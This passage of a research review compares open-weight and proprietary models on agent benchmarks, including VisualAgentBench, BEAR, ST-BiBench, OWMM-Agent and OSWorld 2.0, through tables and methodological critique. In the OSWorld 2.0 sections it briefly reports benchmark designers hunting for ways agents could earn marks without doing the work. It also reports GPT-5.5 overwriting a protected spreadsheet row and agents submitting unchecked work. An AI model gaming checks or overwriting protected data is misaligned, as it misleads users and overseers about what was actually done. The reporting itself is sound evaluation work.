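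Liu and colleagues report that recovery examples significantly improved the fine-tuned models in both environments, but they give no scores for models trained without them. Their figures for GLM-4V, another open model, offer indirect support. They compared its overall success rate with its success rate in attempts that contained a wrong action:

| Environment | GLM-4V, overall | GLM-4V, after an error | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, after an error |
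|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 8.8% | 5.7% | 41.4% | 32.5% |
| Minecraft | 19.8% | 3.1% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Android | 2.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| Websites | 5.5% | 2.5% | 18.2% | 4.3% |
| Page style | 20.6% | 14.4% | 34.5% | 13.6% |

GLM-4V kept about two-thirds of its success rate in the household and page-style tasks, where the researchers had added recovery examples, but less than a sixth in Minecraft, where they had added none. GPT-4o kept most of its success rate in Minecraft, so mistakes there are usually repairable. The evidence is only suggestive, because the Minecraft trajectories came from prompted models and probably contained some natural mistakes.

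GPT-4o itself rarely recovered on phones and websites. Liu and colleagues point out that actions there are often irreversible. The step limit probably matters too. When GPT-4o did recover on Android, it needed an average of 8.3 steps, a third of the 25 rounds allowed, compared with 2.5 out of 100 in the household simulator.

### Numbered marks on the screen

On phones and websites, models identify what to tap or click by number instead of giving its exact position. The harness reads the code behind the screen, finds the elements a user could operate and draws a number on each one, a technique called set-of-marks. To press the button marked 5 on the phone, the model writes "tap(5)". When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CogVLM2 to give an element's position directly, without the marks, it struggled. The household simulator labels objects in a similar way ("2.banana"), and models scored much lower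 without the labels.

All the main scores therefore come from models that had considerable help with seeing. The gap between open and proprietary models might well be wider without the marks, but VisualAgentBench did not test this.

AndroidLab shows that weak vision can sharply lower an open model's score. Xu and colleagues also trained text-only models on the same 726 trajectories, giving them a compressed description of each screen instead of a marked picture. Llama 3.1 8B reached 23.9% this way, while its multimodal relative, Llama 3.2 11B, reached only 10.1% from pictures. The difference was small for Qwen2, at 19.6% from text and 18.1% from pictures. The best proprietary score was 31.2% in both formats, so poor vision cannot be the main reason why Qwen2-VL trailed.

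### The forecast that open models would catch up

Liu and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with larger language models and more high-quality trajectories. They thought it "likely" in the preprint that open models would match or overtake more of the proprietary ones, but wrote in the conference version that open models "may eventually" do so.

Their experiments provide little direct support for either half of the forecast. They did not vary the amount of training data, and they lacked the computing power to test large models properly. The language parts of their open models ranged from 7 to 13 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 had the largest and came second to last, but it was also one of the older models, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

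The prediction about data held up well on Android. In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised an open 9-billion-parameter model from 10.1% to 42.7% on AndroidLab with demonstrations alone, then to 53.6% with added reasoning and reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.6% with prompting. The gain did not require a much larger model, but it used about 98,000 steps of demonstrations, nearly ten times as many as in the Android part of VisualAgentBench. Because these came from human annotators and a public dataset, the result is better evidence for more data than for synthetic data. Xu and colleagues added reinforcement learning partly because models that only imitate fixed demonstrations recover poorly from errors, the weakness that Liu and colleagues had tried to fix by hand.

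The best open-weight models had nearly caught up with proprietary ones on web tasks by November 2026. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports 60.3% for the open-weight Kimi 3.1 Pro and 62.3% for both GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, though each model ran in a different harness.

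## Robot tasks: general models compared, and a specialist trained in simulation

VisualAgentBench labelled the objects in its simulated home, but a robot in a real kitchen has no labels. It must find the tap, judge how far away it is and work out which way the handle turns. Two benchmarks compare general models on such abilities without training them for the tasks, and the best proprietary models lead on both. A third study trained an open-weight model in simulated homes, and the trained model easily beat GPT-4o at the same job.

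### Fourteen separate skills

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR*, divide household activities into 14 skills and test each one separately. They first released the benchmark in October 2025. The skills fall into five categories, which the job of rinsing a cup can illustrate:

- Task planning: recognising that the agent has already picked up the cup and should now approach the tap.
- Spatial reasoning: working out where the tap is in relation to the stove, and how to get there.
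- Bounding boxes: drawing a rectangle around the tap.
- Pointing: giving the exact position of its handle.
- Trajectory reasoning: choosing the arrow that shows which way the handle should move.

A sixth category joins such questions into 35 long episodes from a simulated home. A model passes an episode only if it gets every step right. All 4,469 items use stored pictures and videos, so, as in PCA-Bench, a mistake never changes what the model sees next. Many also test perception alone, so BEAR tests the abilities behind decisions more than the decisions themselves.

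The proprietary models averaged 39.2% and the open ones 25.8%. GPT-5 scored highest of the models at 52.2%, 18.3 points ahead of the best open model, InternVL3-14B, at 33.9%. Claude Sonnet 4, also proprietary, scored 33.1%, slightly below InternVL3-14B. Human volunteers scored 89.4%.

Some of the average gap may come from the set-up. In the main results, every open model received video frames merged into a single input, while every proprietary model received them one at a time. The required answer format also seems to have hurt some models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B pointed to the right place 27% to 43% of the time, depending on the skill, but its boxes overlapped the correct ones by only about 2% on average. A model that can point to a handle should be able to draw a rough box around it, so Qwen was probably writing coordinates on the wrong scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drew poor boxes, with an overlap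 of 10% to 18%, compared with 28% to 37% for the small InternVL3-8B.

### Where GPT-4o went wrong

Qi and colleagues also attributed 88% of GPT-4o's failures in the 35 long episodes to errors in perception or spatial reasoning, and the rest to errors in planning or trajectory reasoning. This breakdown covers only one proprietary model, so it can't explain why open models trail.

The 88% also depends on what the episodes contain. In the published example, an agent has to put an apple in the sink, and four of the six steps test perception or spatial reasoning. If every step were equally hard, two-thirds of the failures would still fall into those categories.

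GPT-4o's errors across all 14 skills are better evidence of a perception problem. Qi and colleagues classed 54.8% of them as perceptual and 22.4% as reasoning errors, with the rest mixed. When they gave GPT-5 tools, including an object detector, a depth estimator and a notebook for recording events, its score rose by 9.1 points. Asking models to reason step by step had much less consistent effects.

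### Two arms, three tests

*ST-BiBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) tests models on a simulated robot with two arms. In the planning test, the model chooses from seven commands, such as "grasp" and "place", and software works out the movements. In the arm-choice test, the model decides which arm should reach for an object, and a wrong choice earns partial credit if the object is near the middle of the table.

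The fine-control test removes the ready-made commands. The model must write 16 numbers for each movement, eight for each gripper: seven for its position and angle, and one for how far it opens. The model receives the exact coordinates of the objects as text.

| Model | Planning | Arm choice | Fine control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 94.3 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 95.0 | 60.2% |
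| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 94.4 | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.4% | 93.8 | not reported |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.4% | 93.3 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54.2% | 90.2 | 25.2% |

The gap between the best proprietary and best open models in the study was 39 points on fine control, 16 on planning and less than two on arm choice. Fine control is largely a problem of geometry, because the model already has the coordinates and has to turn them into a workable movement. Poor visual perception is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the large gap on that task.

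As in VisualAgentBench, the proprietary models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on fine control than two open-weight models. On planning, Claude Sonnet 4 was about level with Qwen3-VL-235B, and GPT-4o scored lower, at 48.4%. In one planning task with a strict order of steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5 58%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each scored 1%, GPT-4o scored 0%, and no open model exceeded 8%.

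Models with similar averages also differed on individual tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 89% of attempts at the grabbing task, the highest score of any model, but in only 2% to 17% of attempts at the other four fine-control tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B had almost the same average, but it scored 46% on grabbing and did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at placing objects.

Wu and colleagues conclude that general intelligence does not automatically make a model skilled with a robot. Differences in reasoning settings could also explain the results, since extra reasoning should help with geometry. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length by default, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does so only if the user turns this on, and the Qwen model was the version without extended reasoning.

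The error analysis also suggests that perception is not always the bottleneck. Perceptual errors made up 54% of GPT-5's failures but 44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini more often put actions in the wrong order or had the two arms get in each other's way.

### OWMM-Agent: training examples from simulated homes

Neither benchmark tests whether training can close the gap. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *OWMM-Agent*, tested this in June 2025 for one job: moving an object from one piece of furniture to another in an unfamiliar home. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues behind PCA-Bench.)

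The robot starts with photographs taken around the home. At each step, the model receives these photographs, the current camera picture and a written summary of what it has done so far. It then chooses one of four actions: find the photograph that shows where to go next, drive to a point, pick something up or put it down. For the last three, it also draws a box on the camera picture to mark the target. Conventional planning software then moves the wheels and the arm.

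The training examples came from simulation, in four steps:

1. The researchers scattered objects around 143 simulated homes. The simulator knows where everything is, so an ordinary planning program could write out the correct actions for each task.
2. A simulated robot carried out the plan while the program recorded its position, its actions and the positions of the objects.
3. A filter kept the moments when the target was in view and, for picking up and putting down, within the arm's reach.
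4. The simulator produced the camera pictures for these moments. Templates turned each one into a question, with the correct action, a box and some brief reasoning as the answer. GPT-4o mini reworded the reasoning for variety.

This produced 21,046 usable episodes. GPT-4o only wrote more varied names for the furniture, so its skill at the task did not limit the quality of the answers. The planning program could look up positions that the trained model must infer from pictures, an advantage no multimodal model has in a real home.

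Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 38-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model InternVL2.5 on about 152,000 examples. Training the larger version took about 18 hours on 24 Nvidia A100 chips. They tested both versions in 30 homes kept out of the training data, with 20 new objects. This is a stricter test than PCA-Bench's, although the robot, the simulator and the form of the task were the same as in training.

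The table gives the results for single steps. The last three rows use a score from 0 to 1 for how close the model's chosen point is to the correct one.

| Skill | Untuned 8B | Tuned 8B | Tuned 38B | GPT-4o | Share closed (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the type of action | 17.5% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 48.5% | 255% |
| Finding the right photograph | 1.3% | 79.0% | 87.5% | 46.5% | 172% |
| Locating the object | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 173% |
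| Locating the furniture | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 429% |
| Locating a point to drive to | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.07 | not meaningful |

The share of the gap closed is available only for the smaller model, because the study has no scores for an untuned 38-billion-parameter model. The share is meaningless in the last row, where the untuned smaller model already beat GPT-4o.

Shares this far above 100% overstate the difference in ability. The location score is zero whenever the model chooses the wrong type of action, which GPT-4o did about half the time. Given the correct action and a single picture, PIVOT, a GPT-4o method that picks among points drawn on the image, scored 0.86 for locating the object. Using 0.86 as the frontier score, with the same base, lowers the share in that row from 173% to 109%.

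GPT-4o also had only instructions to work from, while the tuned models had seen thousands of examples of what this robot could reach. Such conventions seem quick to learn, since the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action 73.3% of the time with only a tenth of the training data. Finding the right photograph took more data, and the score was still only 79.0% with the full set.

### Full episodes and a real robot

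High scores on single steps did not lead to high scores on whole tasks. The tuned 38-billion-parameter model moved the object to the right place in 21.9% of about 300 simulated episodes, and the smaller one did so in 9.5%. GPT-4o succeeded in 0.3%, or about one episode, even with PIVOT or another specialised tool to help it locate things.

The 38-billion-parameter model found the right photograph of the object in 88.6% of episodes and got close to the object in 84.6%, but picked it up in only 38.6%. The rules for picking up were strict, requiring the gripper to come within 15 centimetres of the object. When Chen and colleagues relaxed this to 80 centimetres and doubled the permitted distance between the object and its destination to 1.7 metres, the model completed 51.5% of episodes, while GPT-4o still completed no more than 3%. The relaxed rules are generous, since an object left on the floor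 beside the sofa could still count as delivered.

GPT-4o failed mostly by getting stuck in loops, which happened in roughly 60% of episodes, often because it kept searching the photographs when it should have started driving. The tuned models never got stuck. In VisualAgentBench, however, the fine-tuned open model looped more often, at least in Minecraft, so looping is not a fixed weakness of open models. It may depend more on how familiar a model is with the task and its commands.

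The real-robot test was much smaller, with 30 single decisions based on pictures from a real room. Human operators judged the answers. The 38-billion-parameter model got 27 right, compared with 14 for GPT-4o with either tool. Most of the difference came from choosing a point to drive to, which the tuned model got right all ten times and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o was slightly better at finding the right photograph, with eight out of ten against seven.

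The result is good evidence that training on simulated pictures can carry over to real ones. It provides little evidence about whether the robot could finish a job by itself, because a person had to approve each action for safety before the robot carried it out.

### Which generated data transfer to new tasks

OWMM-Agent changed the homes and objects between training and testing but kept the task the same. *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance* (Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues, March 2026) also changed the task. The study uses the cooking game Overcooked. A model watches a player who has a fault, such as not noticing when the soup has started cooking, and must then either write advice or choose the player's next action.

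The researchers wrote five rule-based players and added faults to them. The correct action is whatever the same player would have done without the fault, so the program can generate answers without extra work. GPT-4o wrote the advice used in training. The researchers then gave the resulting models, based on Meta's Llama 3, a small amount of extra training on new examples and tested them on two recipes that were not in the main training set.

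On the new recipes, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the correct action 56.7% of the time. GPT-4o reached 15.8%, even with a list of possible faults and a written summary of the game. Without the extra examples, the tuned model still chose the correct action 55.0% of the time, but its advice was never right. The study reports no scores for Llama before training, so it is unknown how much of the gap the training closed.

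The researchers also varied the training data for a 1-billion-parameter model. It scored 33.3% on the new recipes when trained on corrected actions alone, and 50.8% when the training also included advice and a task in which the model compares two players' faults. The combined run was three times as long but weighted each dataset equally, so the model probably saw a similar number of corrected actions in both runs. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to diagnose the faults.

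They then added questions about what was happening in the game:

| Added training data | Correct advice | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 50.8% |
| Questions about single pictures | 69.3% | 46.7% |
| Questions about pictures without the list of actions | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Questions about pictures with the list of actions | 79.0% | 52.5% |
| All three | 58.8% | 53.3% |

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that such questions, especially those that connect actions to their results, help with new tasks. Their results support this for advice, but barely for actions. The action scores are consistent with a test of 120 examples, and if that was its size, the best mixture gained only three correct answers. Two of the additions made the model's actions worse, so better descriptions of the game did not reliably produce better choices.

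OWMM-Agent also tested the effect of variety in the training data. With the number of examples fixed at 45,000, using only 30% of the objects or 30% of the homes changed scores by no more than about five points. That still left dozens of homes and objects, so the result does not mean that a handful would be enough.

*ACE-Brain-0.6* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) trained the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B to point to objects, count them and find free space. The training used about 1.5 million examples from robot recordings and other image collections, and detection models labelled the robot images. The model's average score on seven public tests rose from 65.7 to 75.4, compared with 73.7 for GPT-6 Astra, so the gain was 122% of the original gap between the two models.

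*ACE-Brain-0.6* argues that new kinds of question matter more than the number of examples. Its direct evidence is one training run in which doubling the old data raised the score by less than a point. But that run also finished within a point of the version with new kinds of data, so variety helped only slightly more at that stage. The paper also measures only perception, and the Overcooked results are a reason not to assume that its gains would carry over to actions.

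### General models and specialists in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on BEAR, ST-BiBench or the OWMM-Agent tasks, but newer robot tests give some idea of how far general models have come since GPT-4o. In October 2026, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let four proprietary models control a simulated robot and compared them with specialists, models trained to operate robots.

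Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.3 and 76.0 overall, close to the best specialist's 77.5. They were ahead at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using both arms, they scored 46.7 and 45.9, while the four listed specialists scored between 63.2 and 66.1. All these scores include partial credit, so the share of tasks finished in full may be lower. The general models compared were all proprietary, so these results add no new evidence about the gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

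A specialist's large lead over GPT-4o in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a current general model. On tasks like OWMM-Agent's, where conventional software handles the arm, a newer general model may have caught up. Specialists have a clearer advantage when the model must control the grip itself.

The kinds of mistake have changed too. For 12 sets of robot tasks, *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, November 2026) had GPT-6 Astra state the aim of each movement before making it. The model also judged whether each movement had achieved its aim, and the researchers checked its judgments against human labels for 400 actions. Most failures involved physical problems such as a poor grip or bad alignment, and only 0.2% came from choosing the wrong object.

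That figure probably understates perception errors. Du and colleagues count a wrong choice only when the movement contradicts the stated intention, so they would not count a model that names the wrong cup and then picks it up. The change since GPT-4o is still substantial. GPT-6 Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failure.

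## OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0: near parity on short computer tasks, a wide gap on long ones

A single job on a computer can take a model hundreds of actions. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of short computer tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3 was within about a point of Claude Fable 5 by August 2026. OSWorld 2.0 uses much longer tasks. In its first results, from June 2026, two open-weight models completed 4.6% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 20%. Kimi K3 has since closed much of that gap, but newer proprietary models have moved ahead again.

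### A near-tie on two-minute tasks

The original OSWorld dates from April 2024, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the revised version in use today. The agent sees screenshots of a real desktop and works in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and Thunderbird. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Tasks rarely involve more than two programs. The agent either passes or fails each of the 361 tasks, usually with a limit of 100 steps.

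Open-weight models started far behind. In July 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 5.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's own workbook. The next table gives the leading models' scores between July and September 2026. The score for Qwen3.8-27B comes from the official model description by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The others come from Yutori's copy, from Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, and from Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results.

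| Model | Score | Weights of the tested model | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Not public | Alibaba |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Proprietary | Benchmark team, one run |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Proprietary | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | Public | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.3% | Public | Alibaba |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Proprietary | Benchmark team, one run |
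| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Proprietary | Moonshot AI's comparison |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | Public | Xiaomi |

The top score belongs to the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, which is not open-weight. It is the only version of that model that accepts images, which an agent needs to work from screenshots. Alibaba also released weights for a version of Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen describes that version as text-only. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B accepts images, and anyone can download its weights.

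Kimi K3 is therefore the strongest open-weight model in the table. It trails Qwen3.8-Max by 1.3 points, or fewer than five of the 361 tasks. The choice of harness can change a score by much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the benchmark team's workbook, 78.5% in Anthropic's revised harness, and 81.5% when an outside company, Pointer, put it in a framework that can also run code. Neither Moonshot AI nor Qwen describes the harness behind its OSWorld-Verified score, so the order of the models near the top means little. A safer conclusion is that open-weight models have joined the leading group, with one each from three developers.

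The scores may also be close because the test's remaining tasks no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, yet it scored only half a point higher. The tasks have been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train for them.

By November 2026, an open-weight model trained for computer use had beaten both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on OSWorld-Verified. The model, which has 397 billion parameters, is the largest of three described in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). All three are open-weight, built on Qwen3.5, and trained partly on more than four million recorded steps on desktops and websites. The 35-billion-parameter version also beat Kimi K3.

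### 108 workflows, mostly written by people

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026 because they thought high scores on the older test overstated what agents could do. The new test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 48 times as long as the median task in the older test.

In one task, the agent has to submit a travel claim through a clumsy expenses website. It must read the guidelines to find the right account codes, then match emailed receipts with bank charges. The instruction leaves out some of the employee's details, so the agent must find them in an earlier report. A new email arrives while it is working and changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask.

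To make such tasks repeatable, the researchers built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with records that agree with one another. Scheduled messages can change a task partway through. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The researchers also asked a language model to propose tasks, but used its proposals only as a source of ideas. The proposals often had unrealistic input files, combined unrelated operations, or overlooked other ways of reaching a valid result, which left room for cheating. Long workflows seem harder to generate well as synthetic data than single questions, though a task can be useful for training without being good enough for a benchmark.

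### How the checkpoints work

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which test the final state of the computer rather than the steps the agent took. For the travel claim, they might cover the amounts, the account codes and the attached documents.

Programs check most of the results. A language model judges what is harder to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might favour other Claude models. Even if it had given Claude models every mark for these judgments and open-weight models none, the difference would be 11.5 points of partial score, less than half of the gap in the June results. Such a bias could affect binary completion more, because a single wrong judgment can fail a whole task.

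Two people completed every task, and several frontier models then attempted it. The researchers used these attempts to look for ways to earn marks without doing the work, and for correct results that the checks rejected. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

### Results in June 2026

The researchers gave every model up to 500 steps. Some could also batch their actions, which means carrying out several in one step.

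| Model | Actions per step | Binary | Partial | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 103 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 327 |
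| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | 179 |

The open-weight models took one action at a time, so the fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8 under the same rule. It completed 20 of the 108 tasks, and each open-weight model completed five. With so few successes, the true rate for the open-weight models could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%, but that is still below the plausible range for Opus 4.8, which starts at about 12%. (The 20.6% in the top row doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so it may average several runs or leave some tasks out.)

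The test setups still differed. The Claude models used Anthropic's own computer-control tool, while the others wrote short Python commands to move the mouse and type. MiniMax M3 was also limited to 8,000 tokens per response, compared with 16,000 for the rest. The lower limit probably mattered little, because MiniMax M3 wrote only about 220 tokens per step on average, and Kimi K2.6 did no better with the higher limit.

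The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest evidence that the open-weight models' parity on short tasks does not carry over to long ones. In the benchmark team's OSWorld-Verified results, Sonnet scored 72.1%, slightly below Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and MiniMax M3 at 75.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, its partial score was almost double theirs. Its lead in completed tasks, nine to five, is less certain. Because OSWorld 2.0 was new, part of the difference could come from open-weight developers having trained more heavily for the older test, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

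The size of the gap also depends on the step limit. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a results page from one of the benchmark's partners, includes runs limited to 150 steps. In those runs, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks and Kimi K2.6 completed 1.9%, a lead of under three points, compared with nine at 500 steps. GPT-5.5, which batches its actions, completed 13% under either limit. The open-weight models' partial scores kept rising with the limit. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Kimi K2.6's partial score rises from 7.1% at 150 steps to 14.4% at 300 and 22.1% at 500. A higher limit might have raised it further, although the model's completion rate stayed at 4.6% from 300 to 500 steps.

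### What a completed task costs

An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about 12 times as much as one by Kimi K2.6 and about 32 times as much as one by MiniMax M3. Opus generated roughly four times as much text as either, so most of the difference must come from token prices and the amount of input.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the completion rate gives about $411 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $143 for Kimi K2.6 and $52 for MiniMax M3. The open-weight models are much cheaper by this measure, but the comparison is misleading because the five tasks that an open-weight model completes are probably among the easier ones. Somebody also has to check all 108 attempts to find those five, which could easily cost more than running the model.

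A user could also spend the money saved on more attempts, since one run of Opus 4.8 costs as much as about 30 runs of MiniMax M3. This only helps if the user can reliably pick out a successful attempt. On OSWorld-Verified, Simular's Agent S3 system using GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it selected from ten attempts. That is a modest gain for ten times as many attempts, and choosing is likely to be harder when each attempt has 27 things to check.

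On OSWorld 2.0, token use also rises steeply with performance among the proprietary models. GPT-5.5 generated about 37,000 tokens per task and completed 13% of tasks, while Opus 4.8, in its batched run, generated about 224,000 and completed 20.6%. Their partial scores were only five points apart, so the extra tokens went mostly towards finishing tasks that both models could partly complete.

### Results since June

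Within weeks, Moonshot AI reported a score of 58.3 on OSWorld 2.0 for its open-weight model Kimi K3, compared with 66.1 for Claude Fable 5, 62.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. The company does not name the measure, but it is probably the partial score, because its figure of 49.5 for GPT-5.5 matches that model's partial score in the June results, and Yutori lists the Kimi K3 result as a partial score. On that measure, Kimi K3 had passed the June leader and was about eight points behind Fable 5. The gap in the June one-action runs had been 27 points.

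These scores came from different harnesses. The figures for the proprietary models match those Anthropic and OpenAI published, so Moonshot AI probably copied them. The three-point difference between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 is therefore weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better. The 36-point rise from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 is probably too large for the harness alone to explain.

The table below adds the newest proprietary results that Steel.dev listed in late November 2026. The site still lacked the most recent model releases.

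| Model | Partial | Binary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not listed | Anthropic's run, average of five |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google's run, offline subset, best of three |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI's run, batched actions |
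| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 58.3% | Not listed | Moonshot AI's run, harness not stated |

Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of tasks in Snorkel AI's run, so reading its 70.6% score as a completion rate would overstate that rate by more than a factor of two. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Simular's own agent, Sai, had a higher partial score than Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's run, at 73.0%, but completed fewer tasks, at 28.3%.

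The test changed in August, when a new release altered some tasks and their grading. Moonshot AI's notes date from July, so Kimi K3 most likely ran on the June release. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that learn by exploring new software, reports that the offline subset has 82 tasks. Using the subset may not distort scores much, since OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 70.2% on it, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. Even so, *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to control a computer, greys out OpenAI's official score for GPT-6 Astra because that score covers only part of the test.

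With those warnings, Kimi K3 was about 14 points behind GPT-6 Astra and 20 behind Fable 5.1. Its completion rate can only be estimated. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose partial scores were on either side of Kimi K3's, completed 20.6% and 27.3% of tasks. If Kimi K3's completion rate bears a similar relation to its partial score, it would complete between a fifth and a quarter of the tasks, compared with 41.7% for Fable 5.1. That relation can vary, however. GPT-5.5 and the batched run of Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, but their completion rates differed by five points.

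### Why length could widen the gap

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail most tasks of several hundred steps. The table compares it with a slightly more reliable model, again assuming that steps succeed independently and that neither model can correct its mistakes. The two task lengths are the typical number of steps in OSWorld and the average number of actions Opus 4.7 took in OSWorld 2.0.

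| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |

The better model is only 1.2 times as likely to finish the short task but five times as likely to finish the long one, while the gap in percentage points grows only from 12 to 16. At 1,000 steps both models would almost always fail, so that gap would nearly disappear. The results on OSWorld 2.0 are similar. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that analysis completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

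The figures in the table resemble the real scores, and a rough check supports the comparison. Under the same assumptions, a model's score on 318 steps should equal its score on 30 steps raised to the power of 10.6. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, which predicts 15% on OSWorld 2.0, and its actual one-action result was 18.5%. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2%, which predicts 5%, and its actual result was 4.6%. Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%, which predicts 4%, and its actual result was also 4.6%.

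However, the close fit is partly luck. Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 averaged far fewer than 318 steps, and with their own step counts the formula predicts 32% and 15%, well above their actual results. Some attempts may have been short because the model stopped before finishing the task, which would make the prediction too high. But a completion rate of 20% to 24% on tasks under 45 minutes also seems low for models that pass about 80% of two-minute tasks.

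The human completion times also show that step count is not the whole reason the new tasks are hard. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. The researchers called a task easy if the models' average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. One of these short tasks involves closing a pop-up that keeps moving around a hotel booking page, which a person does without thinking. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. The calculation is therefore only an illustration of one way a gap can grow.

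### Lost constraints, hidden state and skipped checks

The researchers also read through the models' attempts and found that the agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough, but lost track of the task as a whole. The agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and handed in work without checking it.

A purchase-order task shows several of these failures together. The agent must record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues send new messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the program's graphical interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one colleague's approval. Both results would still have been wrong even if every individual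 action had been carried out correctly.

The independence assumption fails here because one error can cause many others. A model that overlooks the new budget will make a series of purchases on the wrong basis. Agents can also repair errors, which the calculation rules out, but they rarely tried. Each spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes or fixing them. In the travel claim, one agent read the account codes, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the report without noticing that some fields were wrong.

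The models did worst on tasks that depend on hidden state, meaning facts that the instruction does not supply and the agent has to find and keep up to date, such as the employee details in the old expenses report. Long tasks give an agent more of these facts to remember, and the agents often kept them only in a compressed summary of their own reasoning. Details they had found early were then missing when they produced the final document.

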